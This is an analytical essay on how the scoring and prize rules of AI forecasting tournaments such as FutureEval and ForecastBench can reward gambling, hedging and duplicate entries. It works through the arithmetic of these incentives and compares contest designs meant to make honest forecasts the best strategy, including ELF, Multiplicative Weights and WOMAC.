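The hedging result applies only to a forecaster who is far ahead and knows it, and no AI system is in that position. The top two bots in FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament were about two-thirds of a point per question apart. The near-honesty theorem fits such a close race better, but it covers two contestants, not 274. It also assumes the Brier score and independent questions, whereas FutureEval uses the log score, and both FutureEval and ForecastBench have many related questions. If one event decides ten questions, moving all ten forecasts lowers the expected score by the same amount as moving ten unrelated ones but adds ten times as much variance. Gambling on related questions therefore adds the most variance for a given loss in expected score.

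Gambling is also more attractive when entrants make similar forecasts. Suppose a bot expects to finish 0.5 behind a rival in total Brier score over 300 questions, all with chances near 50%. If the two bots' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the trailing bot has a 39% chance of winning with honest forecasts, and shifting each forecast by 3 points in a random direction reduces that to 34%. If the forecasts differ by only 2 points, perhaps because both bots use the same model and read the same market prices, the trailing bot has a 7% chance with honest forecasts, and the same shifts raise it to 11%.

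Gambling and hedging late in a contest also require entrants to know where they stand. ForecastBench updates its leaderboard nightly, so developers can see their position before each new round, but all forecasts for a round are due within the same 24 hours, so nobody can wait for a rival's forecasts and respond to them. A FutureEval season lasts four months, and some questions can resolve before others open. Developers may therefore know roughly how far behind they are, which is enough information for gambling. A leader who wants to hedge also needs to know which question the rival will gamble on.

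GreeneiBot2 won in spring 2026 by 149 points. Suppose that one question remained, that both bots gave the event a 22% chance, and that GreeneiBot2 reported 22%. If the second-placed bot reported 99.9% and the event happened, it would gain 100 × ln(0.999/0.22) = 151 points on GreeneiBot2 under the log score, enough to win. This gamble would raise its chance of winning from zero to 22%. However many questions remained, no strategy could have more than about a 23% chance against a leader who reported the true probabilities. To gain 149 points, the second-placed bot would have to give the actual outcomes about 4.4 times the probability the leader gave them, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 4.4. GreeneiBot2 could have blocked the gamble by reporting 25% if it had guessed which question its rival would choose.

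If the event didn't happen, the second-place bot would lose 666 points compared with an honest forecast. A developer who wanted only the publicity of first place would accept that risk, but one who could earn money from a lower place might not.

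## Prizes, repeated entries and gaming on real leaderboards

Metaculus does pay for lower places. At the end of a tournament, it adds up each entrant's peer scores, squares the total and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Two entrants with 3,000 and 1,000 points would split the money nine to one.

The spring 2026 bot tournament split a $50,000 pool in proportion to squared point totals, which add up to about 199 million for the top ten bots. GreeneiBot2 scored 5,442 points, which is 29.6 million when squared. If all ten bots qualified for prizes, its share was at most 15%, or about $7,450, and less after prizes for lower-ranked bots. Under the same assumption, second-place Preseen-Atlas earned at most $7,050, so the 149 points between the two bots were worth about $400.

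Gambling on the last question would have given the second-placed bot a 22% chance of first place but cut its average prize by about $1,100, because the prizes for first and second differed so little.

### Squaring the total rewards luck

Squaring the total does create an incentive to accept more variance. Suppose one bot is certain to finish with 4,000 points and another is equally likely to finish with 3,000 or 5,000. Their expected totals are equal, but the first bot's squared total is 16 million and the second's averages 17 million, so the second bot's expected prize is about 6% larger.

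In general, let S be a bot's final total, with mean μ and variance σ². The variance is the average of S² minus μ², so

E[S²] = μ² + σ²

If the bot is almost certain to finish above zero, its expected prize is roughly proportional to this sum, and variance is worth money.

In the spring results, Metaculus gives GreeneiBot2's average as 18.9 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.2 to 22.6. That implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, or a standard deviation of about 540 for the total over 288 questions. The variance of the total is then 1% of its squared mean. For the tenth-placed bot, with 3,750 points over 270 questions, the standard deviation is about 640 and the variance is 2.9% of the squared mean.

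Those percentages measure how much of the expected prize comes from variance. A bot can gain much less than that by adding variance on purpose, because extra variance costs points. On a yes/no question, the gap between a bot's peer score for Yes and for No is 100 × d, where d is the bot's log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), minus the average log odds of its rivals. The bot therefore adds variance by moving away from its rivals, which can mean moving towards 50%. The expected points lost and the variance gained balance at

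f − p = 100 × p(1 − p) × d / μ

where p is the bot's belief and f its best report. If the total might end below zero, μ should be the average total in the cases where it is positive. The table applies this to a bot that believes 70% when its rivals average 60%. It treats the published totals as expected totals, and the last two rows are invented bots with a standard deviation of 600. The prizes are upper limits, calculated as if the top ten had shared the rest of the pool.

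| Expected total | Variance as share of squared mean | Best report | Expected prize, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,442 (first place) | 1.0% | 70.2% | $7,450 |
| 3,750 (tenth place) | 2.9% | 70.3% | $3,540 |
| 1,000 | 36% | 71.0% | $340 |
| 0 | – | 72.5% | $45 |

If all 288 of GreeneiBot2's questions had looked like this one, the best deviation would have raised its expected prize by less than a dollar. This overstates the incentive, because a large total for one entrant also increases the sum that the pool is divided by. That effect removes about 60% of the benefit of variance for an entrant who already holds 15% of the pool. Above a 25% share, variance reduces the expected prize.

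A bot whose expected final score is zero has the strongest incentive to exaggerate its forecasts, because it wins prize money when it is lucky and loses none when it is unlucky. But honest forecasts would earn it at most $45, and the best deviation from them would add about $4.

Metaculus says the rule is "effectively proper for the top quartile of forecasters" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and that entrants near zero might gain a tiny amount by extremizing. Both statements hold up. The top quartile of the spring tournament was 43 bots. The bot in 41st place, futuresearch, averaged at least 16 points over 51 questions, so its total was above 800. At that level the distortion is only about one percentage point.

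The condition about independent questions matters more, because adding the same variance on related questions lowers a bot's expected score less. If the questions came in groups of ten, with each group depending on a single event, GreeneiBot2's best report would rise from 70.2% to about 72%. Short contests are also less safe from gaming. MiniBench, the fortnightly $1,000 contest, has about 60 questions according to Metaculus. If it divides its prizes the same way, a bot as good as GreeneiBot2 would do best to report about 71%.

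### Entering more than once

A bigger weakness of the squared rule is that it rewards duplicate entries. If GreeneiBot2's developer had secretly entered an identical second bot, each bot would have earned its own prize, and the developer's share would have risen from at most 15% to about 26%. The developer would have gained over $5,000 without changing any forecasts.

In a contest where only rank matters, an identical copy is useless but a slightly different one is another chance to be lucky. Suppose K entries are equally skilled and their scores differ only by independent luck. The chance that any one of them scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above average is about 7%, but the chance that at least one of ten does so is

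1 − 0.933¹⁰ = 0.50

On average, the best of two entries finishes 0.56 standard deviations above the group's true level, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

With a standard deviation of 540 points, the best of two equally good bots would finish about 300 points above their true level on average, twice GreeneiBot2's winning margin. The best of ten would gain about 830 points and the best of 100 about 1,350. The best of several variants of one bot would gain less because the variants make many of the same mistakes. If their totals had a correlation of ρ, the gain would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). FutureSearch, the company behind the futuresearch bot, ran one model with two different sets of agent software and found a correlation of 0.91 between their scores (*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*, 2026). At that correlation, the best of ten variants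 would still gain about 250 points. The actual gain is probably larger, because some of the correlation comes from question difficulty, which peer scores remove.

Metaculus has rules against this. Its general competition rules (Metaculus, 2025) allow one entry per person, and anyone who enters twice, including under a second identity, loses all their entries. For the bot tournament, *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user, bans human involvement in the forecasts, and requires developers to let Metaculus inspect their code. These rules protect the prize money fairly well. Two people can still run nearly the same program, and anyone can reuse the code of nostreambot, which came 11th in spring. But the general rules also require forecasts to be an entrant's own work, and Metaculus could spot an exact copy when inspecting the code.

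The ranking is less well protected than the prizes. In 2024, Metaculus allowed only one bot per person or team. The 2026 wording limits only how many bots can win prizes, so a developer who wants publicity can enter several. Two bots under Preseen's name finished second and fifth in spring.

ForecastBench pays no prize money, so the main reward is a high rank. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, also offers public recognition and a possible blog post about the team's method. Teams email for access and can then enter every round. The announcement mentions no limit on entries per team. Even a limit of three per round would allow a team 78 entries a year, because rounds are held every two weeks.

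Several teams already have more than one entry. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found three entries from the company Torchcast at the top of the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. xAI also had more than one entry. Some entries are anonymous, and the main leaderboard hides them by default. One of these ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. If a team can enter ten anonymous variants and later put its name to the best, readers will see one impressive system and have no way of knowing about the other nine.

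Each new entry waits 50 days before it joins the main leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues chose this period because rankings took about that long to become reliable. The wait reduces the luck in each entry's score but does not limit the number of entries, and a team can submit to three more rounds in that time. Some luck also remains, since only about 70% of the models in the top quartile on market questions stay there after the wait, according to Dominus.

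### How lucky is the best of 527?

The same arithmetic applies to the 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested against the market price. Many were the organisers' own runs of standard models rather than attempts by ambitious developers, but the top of the list is still the best of many entries.

Without a correction for multiple tests, 90 of the entries might be as good as the market. Two of them looked significantly better, which is about as many as luck would produce if all 90 were exactly as good.

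Dominus gives a confidence interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi's lead of 0.022, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.009. If 90 entries had no advantage and this much noise, the best would lead by 2.5 × 0.009 = 0.022 on average, the same as Cassi. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 looks strong for a single entry, but at least one of those 90 would do that well about 30% of the time.

This probably overstates the role of luck. Many of the 90 entries were similar, and some were surely a little worse than the market, so there were fewer chances to be lucky. One of Cassi's systems also came sixth out of 173 bots in the spring FutureEval tournament, which is evidence that its systems are good. But that tournament compared bots with other bots, so it can't settle whether Cassi beats the market. Testing the same system against the market on new questions could.

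### Selection without intent

A developer can benefit from this without planning to. Suppose a developer runs two versions of a bot in MiniBench on 60 independent questions, each with a 70% chance of Yes, and keeps whichever scores better. The honest version reports 70% and the other exaggerates to 80%. Under the log score, the exaggerated version wins if at least 46 of the 60 events happen, which has a 16% chance. The developer would then keep the overconfident version and believe testing had shown it was better. With 300 questions, the chance falls to about 2%.

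Real developers compare many versions, which makes it more likely that one wins by luck. They may also not know why a version scored better, so they can mistake a lucky, overconfident version for a real improvement. The forecasts that reach the leaderboard are then more extreme than the evidence supports, even though nobody tried to exploit the scoring rule.

The best defence is a bigger test set. FutureSearch tests each change on BTF-3, its set of 1,907 questions about past events. Each test takes hours and costs about $2,000. On roughly 1,800 questions, its main system's clearest lead over a rival was 0.010, with a margin of error of 0.003. On a 300-question season, the margin would be about 0.007, so developers often couldn't tell a real improvement of 0.005 from luck. With that much noise, the best of ten equally good versions would look about 0.004 better than it is.

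FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit any benchmark it repeatedly tests against, including FutureSearch's own, and treats live tournaments as the final check. This is sensible as long as the team doesn't use the live results to pick among many versions. The 2024 Metaculus rules counted tuning a bot to do well on open or upcoming questions as human involvement, but allowed developers to test on closed questions.

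Organisers that enter many bots also create a selection effect, without meaning to. Metaculus itself entered 62 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, to compare the models behind them. In its ranking of 65 such bots against one another, the top bot, built on GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points. If all 65 had been equally skilled, the best would still have averaged 4 or 5 points by luck. GPT-5.1 is therefore very likely better than the typical model on the list. Its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.6 at the same high reasoning setting, and the gap between the two could easily be luck.

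Early leaderboard rankings can reflect luck. Good Judgment observed that four Google DeepMind entries were ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still ahead in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment called the earlier result noise, which is a fair description of the three entries that dropped back. AI systems could still have been catching up, though, and 17 entries were ahead in July.

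### Has anyone gamed a forecasting contest?

Entrants do compete strategically in forecasting contests between people. The clearest case is still Andrew Landgraf's win in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, for which he modelled his rivals as well as the games. *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle, puts the field at more than 440 competitors, and Ohio State University's *Andrew Landgraf (Statistics PhD '15) Wins 1st Place Prize* (2017) confirms the win.

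Landgraf trained his model of the rivals on submissions from the 2015 contest, then simulated the leaderboard 10,000 times to choose what to submit. He estimated that his honest probabilities had a 15% chance of winning one of the five prizes and that the optimised submission had a 25% chance. The optimised submission consisted of two entries, so part of the gain came from having a second chance. One win in a field of hundreds can't confirm these estimates.

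Arfa and Femiano (2015), in *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, also advised other entrants to gamble more. They reported that most of the entrants at the top and bottom of that year's ranking had adjusted a few games by hand. Gambling should produce this pattern, since those who guess right rise to the top and those who guess wrong sink. The contest suited gambling because entrants gave probabilities for all 2,278 possible matchups, but a 68-team knockout tournament has only 67 games.

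There is no documented case of an AI developer modelling rivals, entering secret copies or deliberately misreporting a system's beliefs to win a forecasting benchmark. The closest examples are more innocent. GPT-4.5 copied market prices in response to its prompt, which harmed no rival. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and lets a language model reconsider when the two are far apart. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that this version beat an otherwise similar one from Cassi by nearly 0.01 in Brier score. Using a price as evidence is good forecasting, even if it makes the leaderboard harder to interpret.

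The best evidence about what developers do comes from Metaculus's surveys. After the fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that capping forecasts at a minimum and maximum was the practice most strongly linked to good results in that survey (r = 0.48). Capping is the opposite of gambling, because it limits a bot's largest penalties and also its largest gains. In spring 2026 the link had disappeared (r = −0.03).

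The spring survey also asked whether developers used code to make their forecasts more extreme. Metaculus found that those who did tended to have lower average scores (r = −0.30, p = 0.055, from 41 bots), but no link was statistically significant after correction for the 33 features in the analysis. Even if it were significant, we could not learn much about gaming from this one, because some developers extremize to improve accuracy, believing that language models are too cautious, while a developer gambling for first place would expect a lower average.

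None of the 33 features concerns rivals' forecasts. Developers also have to complete the survey to collect their prizes, so anyone who broke a rule has a good reason not to mention it. The surveys therefore can't rule out strategic play. But the prize calculations show that a developer who spent a week modelling rival bots to exploit the squared total would earn about a dollar, so it is plausible that nobody does this, at least at Metaculus.

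A developer who wanted to be first on ForecastBench would have more to gain and plenty of past forecasts to work from. The organisers publish every forecast set the day after submission, and Dominus used 2,065 of these files, while Landgraf had one year of old submissions.

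## Contest designs that reward honest forecasts

Developers who gamble on a last question or enter several versions of a bot are responding to the contest's rules, which organisers can change. An ideal contest would be incentive-compatible, meaning that honest reporting is each entrant's best strategy, and would identify the best forecaster without needing a huge number of questions. Srinivasan and colleagues add that the same forecasts and outcomes should always produce the same winner.

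The first and third requirements conflict. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative. An entrant has infinitely many possible reports, but for each set of outcomes they can only win or lose. Some different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and an entrant who believes one of them loses nothing by submitting another. (A contest that always gave the prize to the first person to register would give nobody a reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either.)

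### A lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner by lottery. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, each of the n entrants starts with an equal chance of the prize, and the organisers adjust it by how well the entrant did compared with the others:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the other entrants)

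The score can be any strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. This table shows the lottery for three forecasters on the OpenAI question.

| Report | Chance of winning if OpenAI files | Chance of winning if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.2% | 40.2% |
| 70% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 80% | 36.2% | 26.2% |

As with the peer score, subtracting the rivals' average and rescaling the result do not change the best report, so an honest report maximises an entrant's chance of winning whatever the rivals do. Suppose the two entrants who both believe 70% compete for one prize, and one of them reports 70%. If the highest score wins, the other can raise their chance from 50% to 70% by reporting 71%. Under ELF, reporting 71% lowers that chance very slightly, and reporting 100% lowers it to 45.5%.

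Making each entrant's chance of winning equal to their share of the total score distorts reports, because the total depends on the outcome. If an honest rival reports 70%, an entrant who also believes 70% does best by reporting about 62.5%.

ELF rewards honest forecasts but often picks the wrong winner. If two forecasters compete on one question about an event that really has a 70% chance, the one who says 70% beats the one who says 60% only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible contest between two forecasters on one question can do better.

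When a contest has many questions, the organisers can run a separate lottery on each one, award a point to each winner, and give the prize to the entrant with the most points. Honesty is still the best strategy if entrants consider the questions independent, since a better chance of any point means a better chance of the prize. The organisers must wait until all the forecasts are in before drawing the lotteries, because an entrant who knew they could no longer win would have no reason to report honestly.

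ELF also needs a score with a limited range, which rules out the ordinary log score. Metaculus could still use the log score, because it already limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. But the score would span 6.9 points, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would make typical differences between forecasters about a third as large as under the Brier score. The lotteries would then be even closer to random.

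### How many questions a lottery needs

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of questions ELF needs to find a near-best forecaster grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of entrants. If everyone were honest, a contest won by the highest score would need a number of questions that grows only with log n.

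The spring 2026 bot tournament, with 173 bots and 297 questions, illustrates the problem. Suppose one bot always gave 100% to the right answer and every other bot gave it 0%. The perfect bot would have a 2 in 173 chance of winning the point on each question, so it could expect 3.4 points and each rival 1.7. But the luckiest of the 172 rivals would usually get five or six points, so the perfect bot would win only about 10% of the time. A more realistic favourite, with an average Brier score 0.05 better than its rivals', would win about 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an average bot.

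Frongillo and colleagues propose a different lottery, based on a standard machine-learning algorithm called Multiplicative Weights. The organisers add up each entrant's Brier scores and draw one winner, with chances in proportion to

exp(−η × total Brier score)

The organisers choose the constant η. If η is zero, every entrant has the same chance of winning, and if it is very large, the entrant with the best total nearly always wins. When η is small, one question changes an entrant's chance of winning only slightly, and almost in proportion to the change in their score, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising a proper score. Adding random noise to the totals and giving the prize to the entrant with the highest resulting total has a similar effect.

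Honesty is only approximately optimal under this design. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below 0.25, any report more than 4η from the entrant's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. This limit is very cautious. A bot that has a small chance of winning and believes 70% when its rivals all say 60% has much less reason to deviate than the limit allows. The last column of the table shows how much more likely an entrant is to win than a rival whose total Brier score is 3 points worse, or 0.01 per question over 300 questions.

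| η | Proven limit on misreporting | Best report for a belief of 70% | Advantage from a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 5 points | 70.1% | 1.04 times |
| 0.1 | 40 points | 70.4% | 1.35 times |
| 1 | none | 76% | 20 times |

A contest as short as FutureEval's therefore can't both strongly guarantee honesty and reliably pick out a slightly better bot. Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping low scorers from the draw, which they expect would let organisers use a larger η.

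The next table uses formulas from Frongillo and colleagues to show how many questions are enough for a 95% chance that the winner's expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| Entrants | Highest score wins, all honest | Multiplicative Weights | ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 119,800 | 29,600 |
| 173 | 1,630 | 176,800 | 819,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 211,900 | 5,640,000 |

These formulas cover the worst case, so real contests would need fewer questions. Going from 10 entrants to 1,000 less than doubles the number of questions in the formula for Multiplicative Weights but multiplies the number for ELF by about 190. ELF has the better guarantee only in contests with up to 37 entrants.

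It is still unknown whether an exactly honest contest could need as few questions as an approximately honest one. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, adapt ELF to contests that select a forecaster in every round. The disadvantage of exact honesty in their design grows with the number of entrants, and they suspect, but have not proved, that this is unavoidable. They think exact honesty is valuable because entrants who can't gain from strategy can put their effort into better forecasts. Frongillo and colleagues would reduce wasted effort by choosing a smaller η, which requires more questions.

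### Scoring against the most accurate peers

WOMAC (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, doesn't use a lottery. They argue that winner-take-all contests go wrong because outcomes are noisy. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a worse Brier score (0.88) than one who said 60% (0.16). If the organisers could score forecasts by their squared distance from the true probability, the first forecaster would get 0.0001 and the second 0.30.

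Srinivasan and colleagues prove that in such an idealised contest, honest reporting is an equilibrium even if only first place counts. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The questions are independent and of the same kind.
- Entrants make their errors independently of one another.
- Errors are symmetric around the truth and follow the same pattern wherever the truth lies.
- Each entrant considers the truth more likely to be near their own forecast than far from it.

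Errors that follow a bell curve would meet this condition if the entrants had no prior leaning about where the truth lies. The proof compares two possible reports, one nearer to the entrant's belief than the other. For every possible truth that favours the farther report, there is a mirror-image truth that favours the nearer one by the same amount. The entrant considers the mirror-image truth more likely, so the nearer report has the better chance of winning, and the best report is the belief itself.

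This guarantee is weaker than ELF's because it holds only if the other entrants are honest too. That condition makes it consistent with the proof that no contest without randomness can be strictly incentive-compatible.

Organisers don't know the true probabilities, so WOMAC estimates them from the entrants' own forecasts. For each entrant and each question, the organisers:

1. set aside that entrant and that question;
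2. rank the remaining entrants by their squared error on the other questions;
3. average the forecasts that roughly the top 5% of them gave on the question;
4. score the entrant by the squared distance between their forecast and that average.

The entrant with the lowest total wins. Each entrant's target leaves out their own forecasts so that they can't move it, and leaves out the question being scored so that it doesn't favour people who happened to be lucky on that question.

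This removes most of the advantage of gambling. The entrant who was 0.08 behind with one question left could win 70% of the time by reporting 100%. Under WOMAC, however, if the top peers' average is 68%, reporting 100% adds 0.1024 to that entrant's total whatever the outcome, while the leader's honest 70% adds 0.0004 to the leader's.

### What the tests measured

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past contests between people. They used forecasts from the 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in the 2023 prediction contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten. They also used forecasts from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by a US intelligence research agency, keeping 304 people and 58 questions after removing those with too few answers.

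They drew 150 random sets of questions for each set size, from 5 to 40 questions. They scored everyone on each set with both WOMAC and ordinary squared error, then checked which score better predicted people's squared error on 10 other questions. WOMAC had the higher correlation in both contests, though its advantage was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the Astral Codex Ten data, that advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, and it made little difference whether the contest had 100 people or all 1,683.

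This is good evidence that WOMAC finds skilled people faster when questions are scarce. It can't show whether WOMAC encourages honest forecasts, because everyone in the data was forecasting under the old rules, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also say that WOMAC is too complex for them to analyse its incentives directly, so their equilibrium proof covers only the idealised contest.

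### Predicting one's peers

One objection is that entrants would try to predict what the top peers will say. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that these peers are chosen for their accuracy on real outcomes, so an honest entrant should expect their average to be close to the truth.

That reply fails for an entrant who knows something the others don't. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to believe OpenAI has a 90% chance of filing, but expects the top peers to average 70%. Reporting 90% instead of 70% improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 but worsens the expected WOMAC score by the same amount, because WOMAC's target is the peers' average. ForecastBench's old provisional scores, which compared forecasts with later market prices, had the same flaw.

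AI entrants make the problem worse because many of them run on the same few models. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covers the fall 2025 tournament, describes a field in which "everyone is using frontier models". The top 5% of 173 bots is eight or nine bots. If six of eight share a model that gives an event a 60% chance because of a gap in its training data, and the other two forecast 80%, the target is 65%. A bot that avoids the mistake and forecasts 80% then scores worse than one that repeats it.

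Shared models also violate the proof's assumption of independent errors. With a human crowd, Srinivasan and colleagues can rely on individual mistakes to cancel out, but averaging eight copies of the same mistake doesn't remove it. A developer with several good bots could also move the target, because WOMAC excludes only the entry it is scoring, not the developer's other entries.

If organisers took the target from a more varied group, such as the Pros, a bot that had become better than the Pros would lose points wherever its forecasts differed from theirs. Bots and Pros are now nearly level, so this would be a poor time to treat the Pros' forecasts as the right answer. For AI contests, WOMAC would be more useful as a second column beside the ordinary score. A large gap between the two scores could alert organisers to a bot that had been lucky or had information its rivals lacked.

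### Paying for scores instead of ranks

Organisers can avoid the incentives that rank-based prizes create by paying everyone according to a strictly proper score. They can't pay in proportion to peer scores, because these add up to zero. Metaculus drops the negative totals and pays in proportion to the squares of the rest. In an example in Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, a forecaster with 300 points gets $48 from a $1,000 pool. Without the squaring, the payment would be $143, and forecasters far above zero would have almost no reason to gamble, but those near zero would still have one, as they do now.

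ELF's formula avoids both problems if the organisers use it to divide the money instead of the chances of winning, but it divides the money almost equally. In a $50,000 tournament with 173 bots, an average bot would get $289 and one with an average Brier score 0.05 better would get $303. An extra $14 gives developers little reason to spend months improving a bot. Witkowski and colleagues also favour contests because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

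A play-money prediction market can award a single prize, with each trader's chance of winning proportional to their final balance. This gives traders a reason to maximise their expected balance, but on a trading benchmark such as *Prediction Arena*, that would still mean staking everything on each favourable bet.

### Tied ranks, more questions and fewer entries

Metaculus already publishes confidence intervals for bots' average scores. It could use them to list every bot that it can't statistically distinguish from the leader as joint first. GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas would then have shared the spring 2026 title, and neither could have gained anything by gambling on the last question.

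Tied ranks would still give an entrant just outside the top group as much reason to gamble as one just behind the leader has now. They would also favour entrants with uncertain scores. The futuresearch bot would have tied with GreeneiBot2 because it had only 51 answers, which left its average very uncertain. Organisers would need to set a minimum number of questions, or bots could reach joint first by answering a few and stopping. Claims that AI has reached parity with superforecasters have a similar weakness, since any gap is harder to detect with fewer questions.

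More questions help every design, but slowly. Separating GreeneiBot2 from Preseen-Atlas by two standard errors would take about 19,000 independent questions if the two bots' scores varied independently, and fewer if they tended to rise and fall together. Bots, unlike human forecasters, can answer that many. Finding 19,000 events that don't depend on one another is harder, because template-based software mostly produces more questions about the same few data series.

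Limits on entries matter under all these designs, especially lotteries. Under ELF, every extra entry, even an identical copy, adds another chance to win. A developer with one of the 173 bots who added nine copies of it would raise their chance of winning from 0.6% to 5.5%. Metaculus limits the number of prize-eligible bots. ForecastBench could similarly limit publicity by asking each team to name one official entry before its forecasts are due and marking the others as experiments.

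Monroe and colleagues also suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard during a contest, which would make hedging and gambling harder. ForecastBench could publish results once a quarter instead of nightly and lose little.

### Who uses these designs

Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used ELF or the mechanism of Frongillo and colleagues, and they think randomness is an important reason. No AI forecasting benchmark is known to have adopted either mechanism or WOMAC. Ezra Karger helped create both WOMAC and ForecastBench, but ForecastBench still ranks systems by their difficulty-adjusted Brier scores against real outcomes.

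AI benchmarks have adopted simpler measures. Metaculus's peer score subtracts the other entrants' average score from each entrant's own, as ELF does, and Metaculus's prize formula pays many entrants instead of one.

Lotteries also have a problem on leaderboards that better mathematics can't fix. A lottery makes honesty the best strategy only if the draw decides who gets the reward. Metaculus could award a cash prize that way, but ForecastBench's main reward is publicity. If it drew a winner at random while publishing everyone's scores, journalists and customers would still look at the scores, so developers would still want the highest one.
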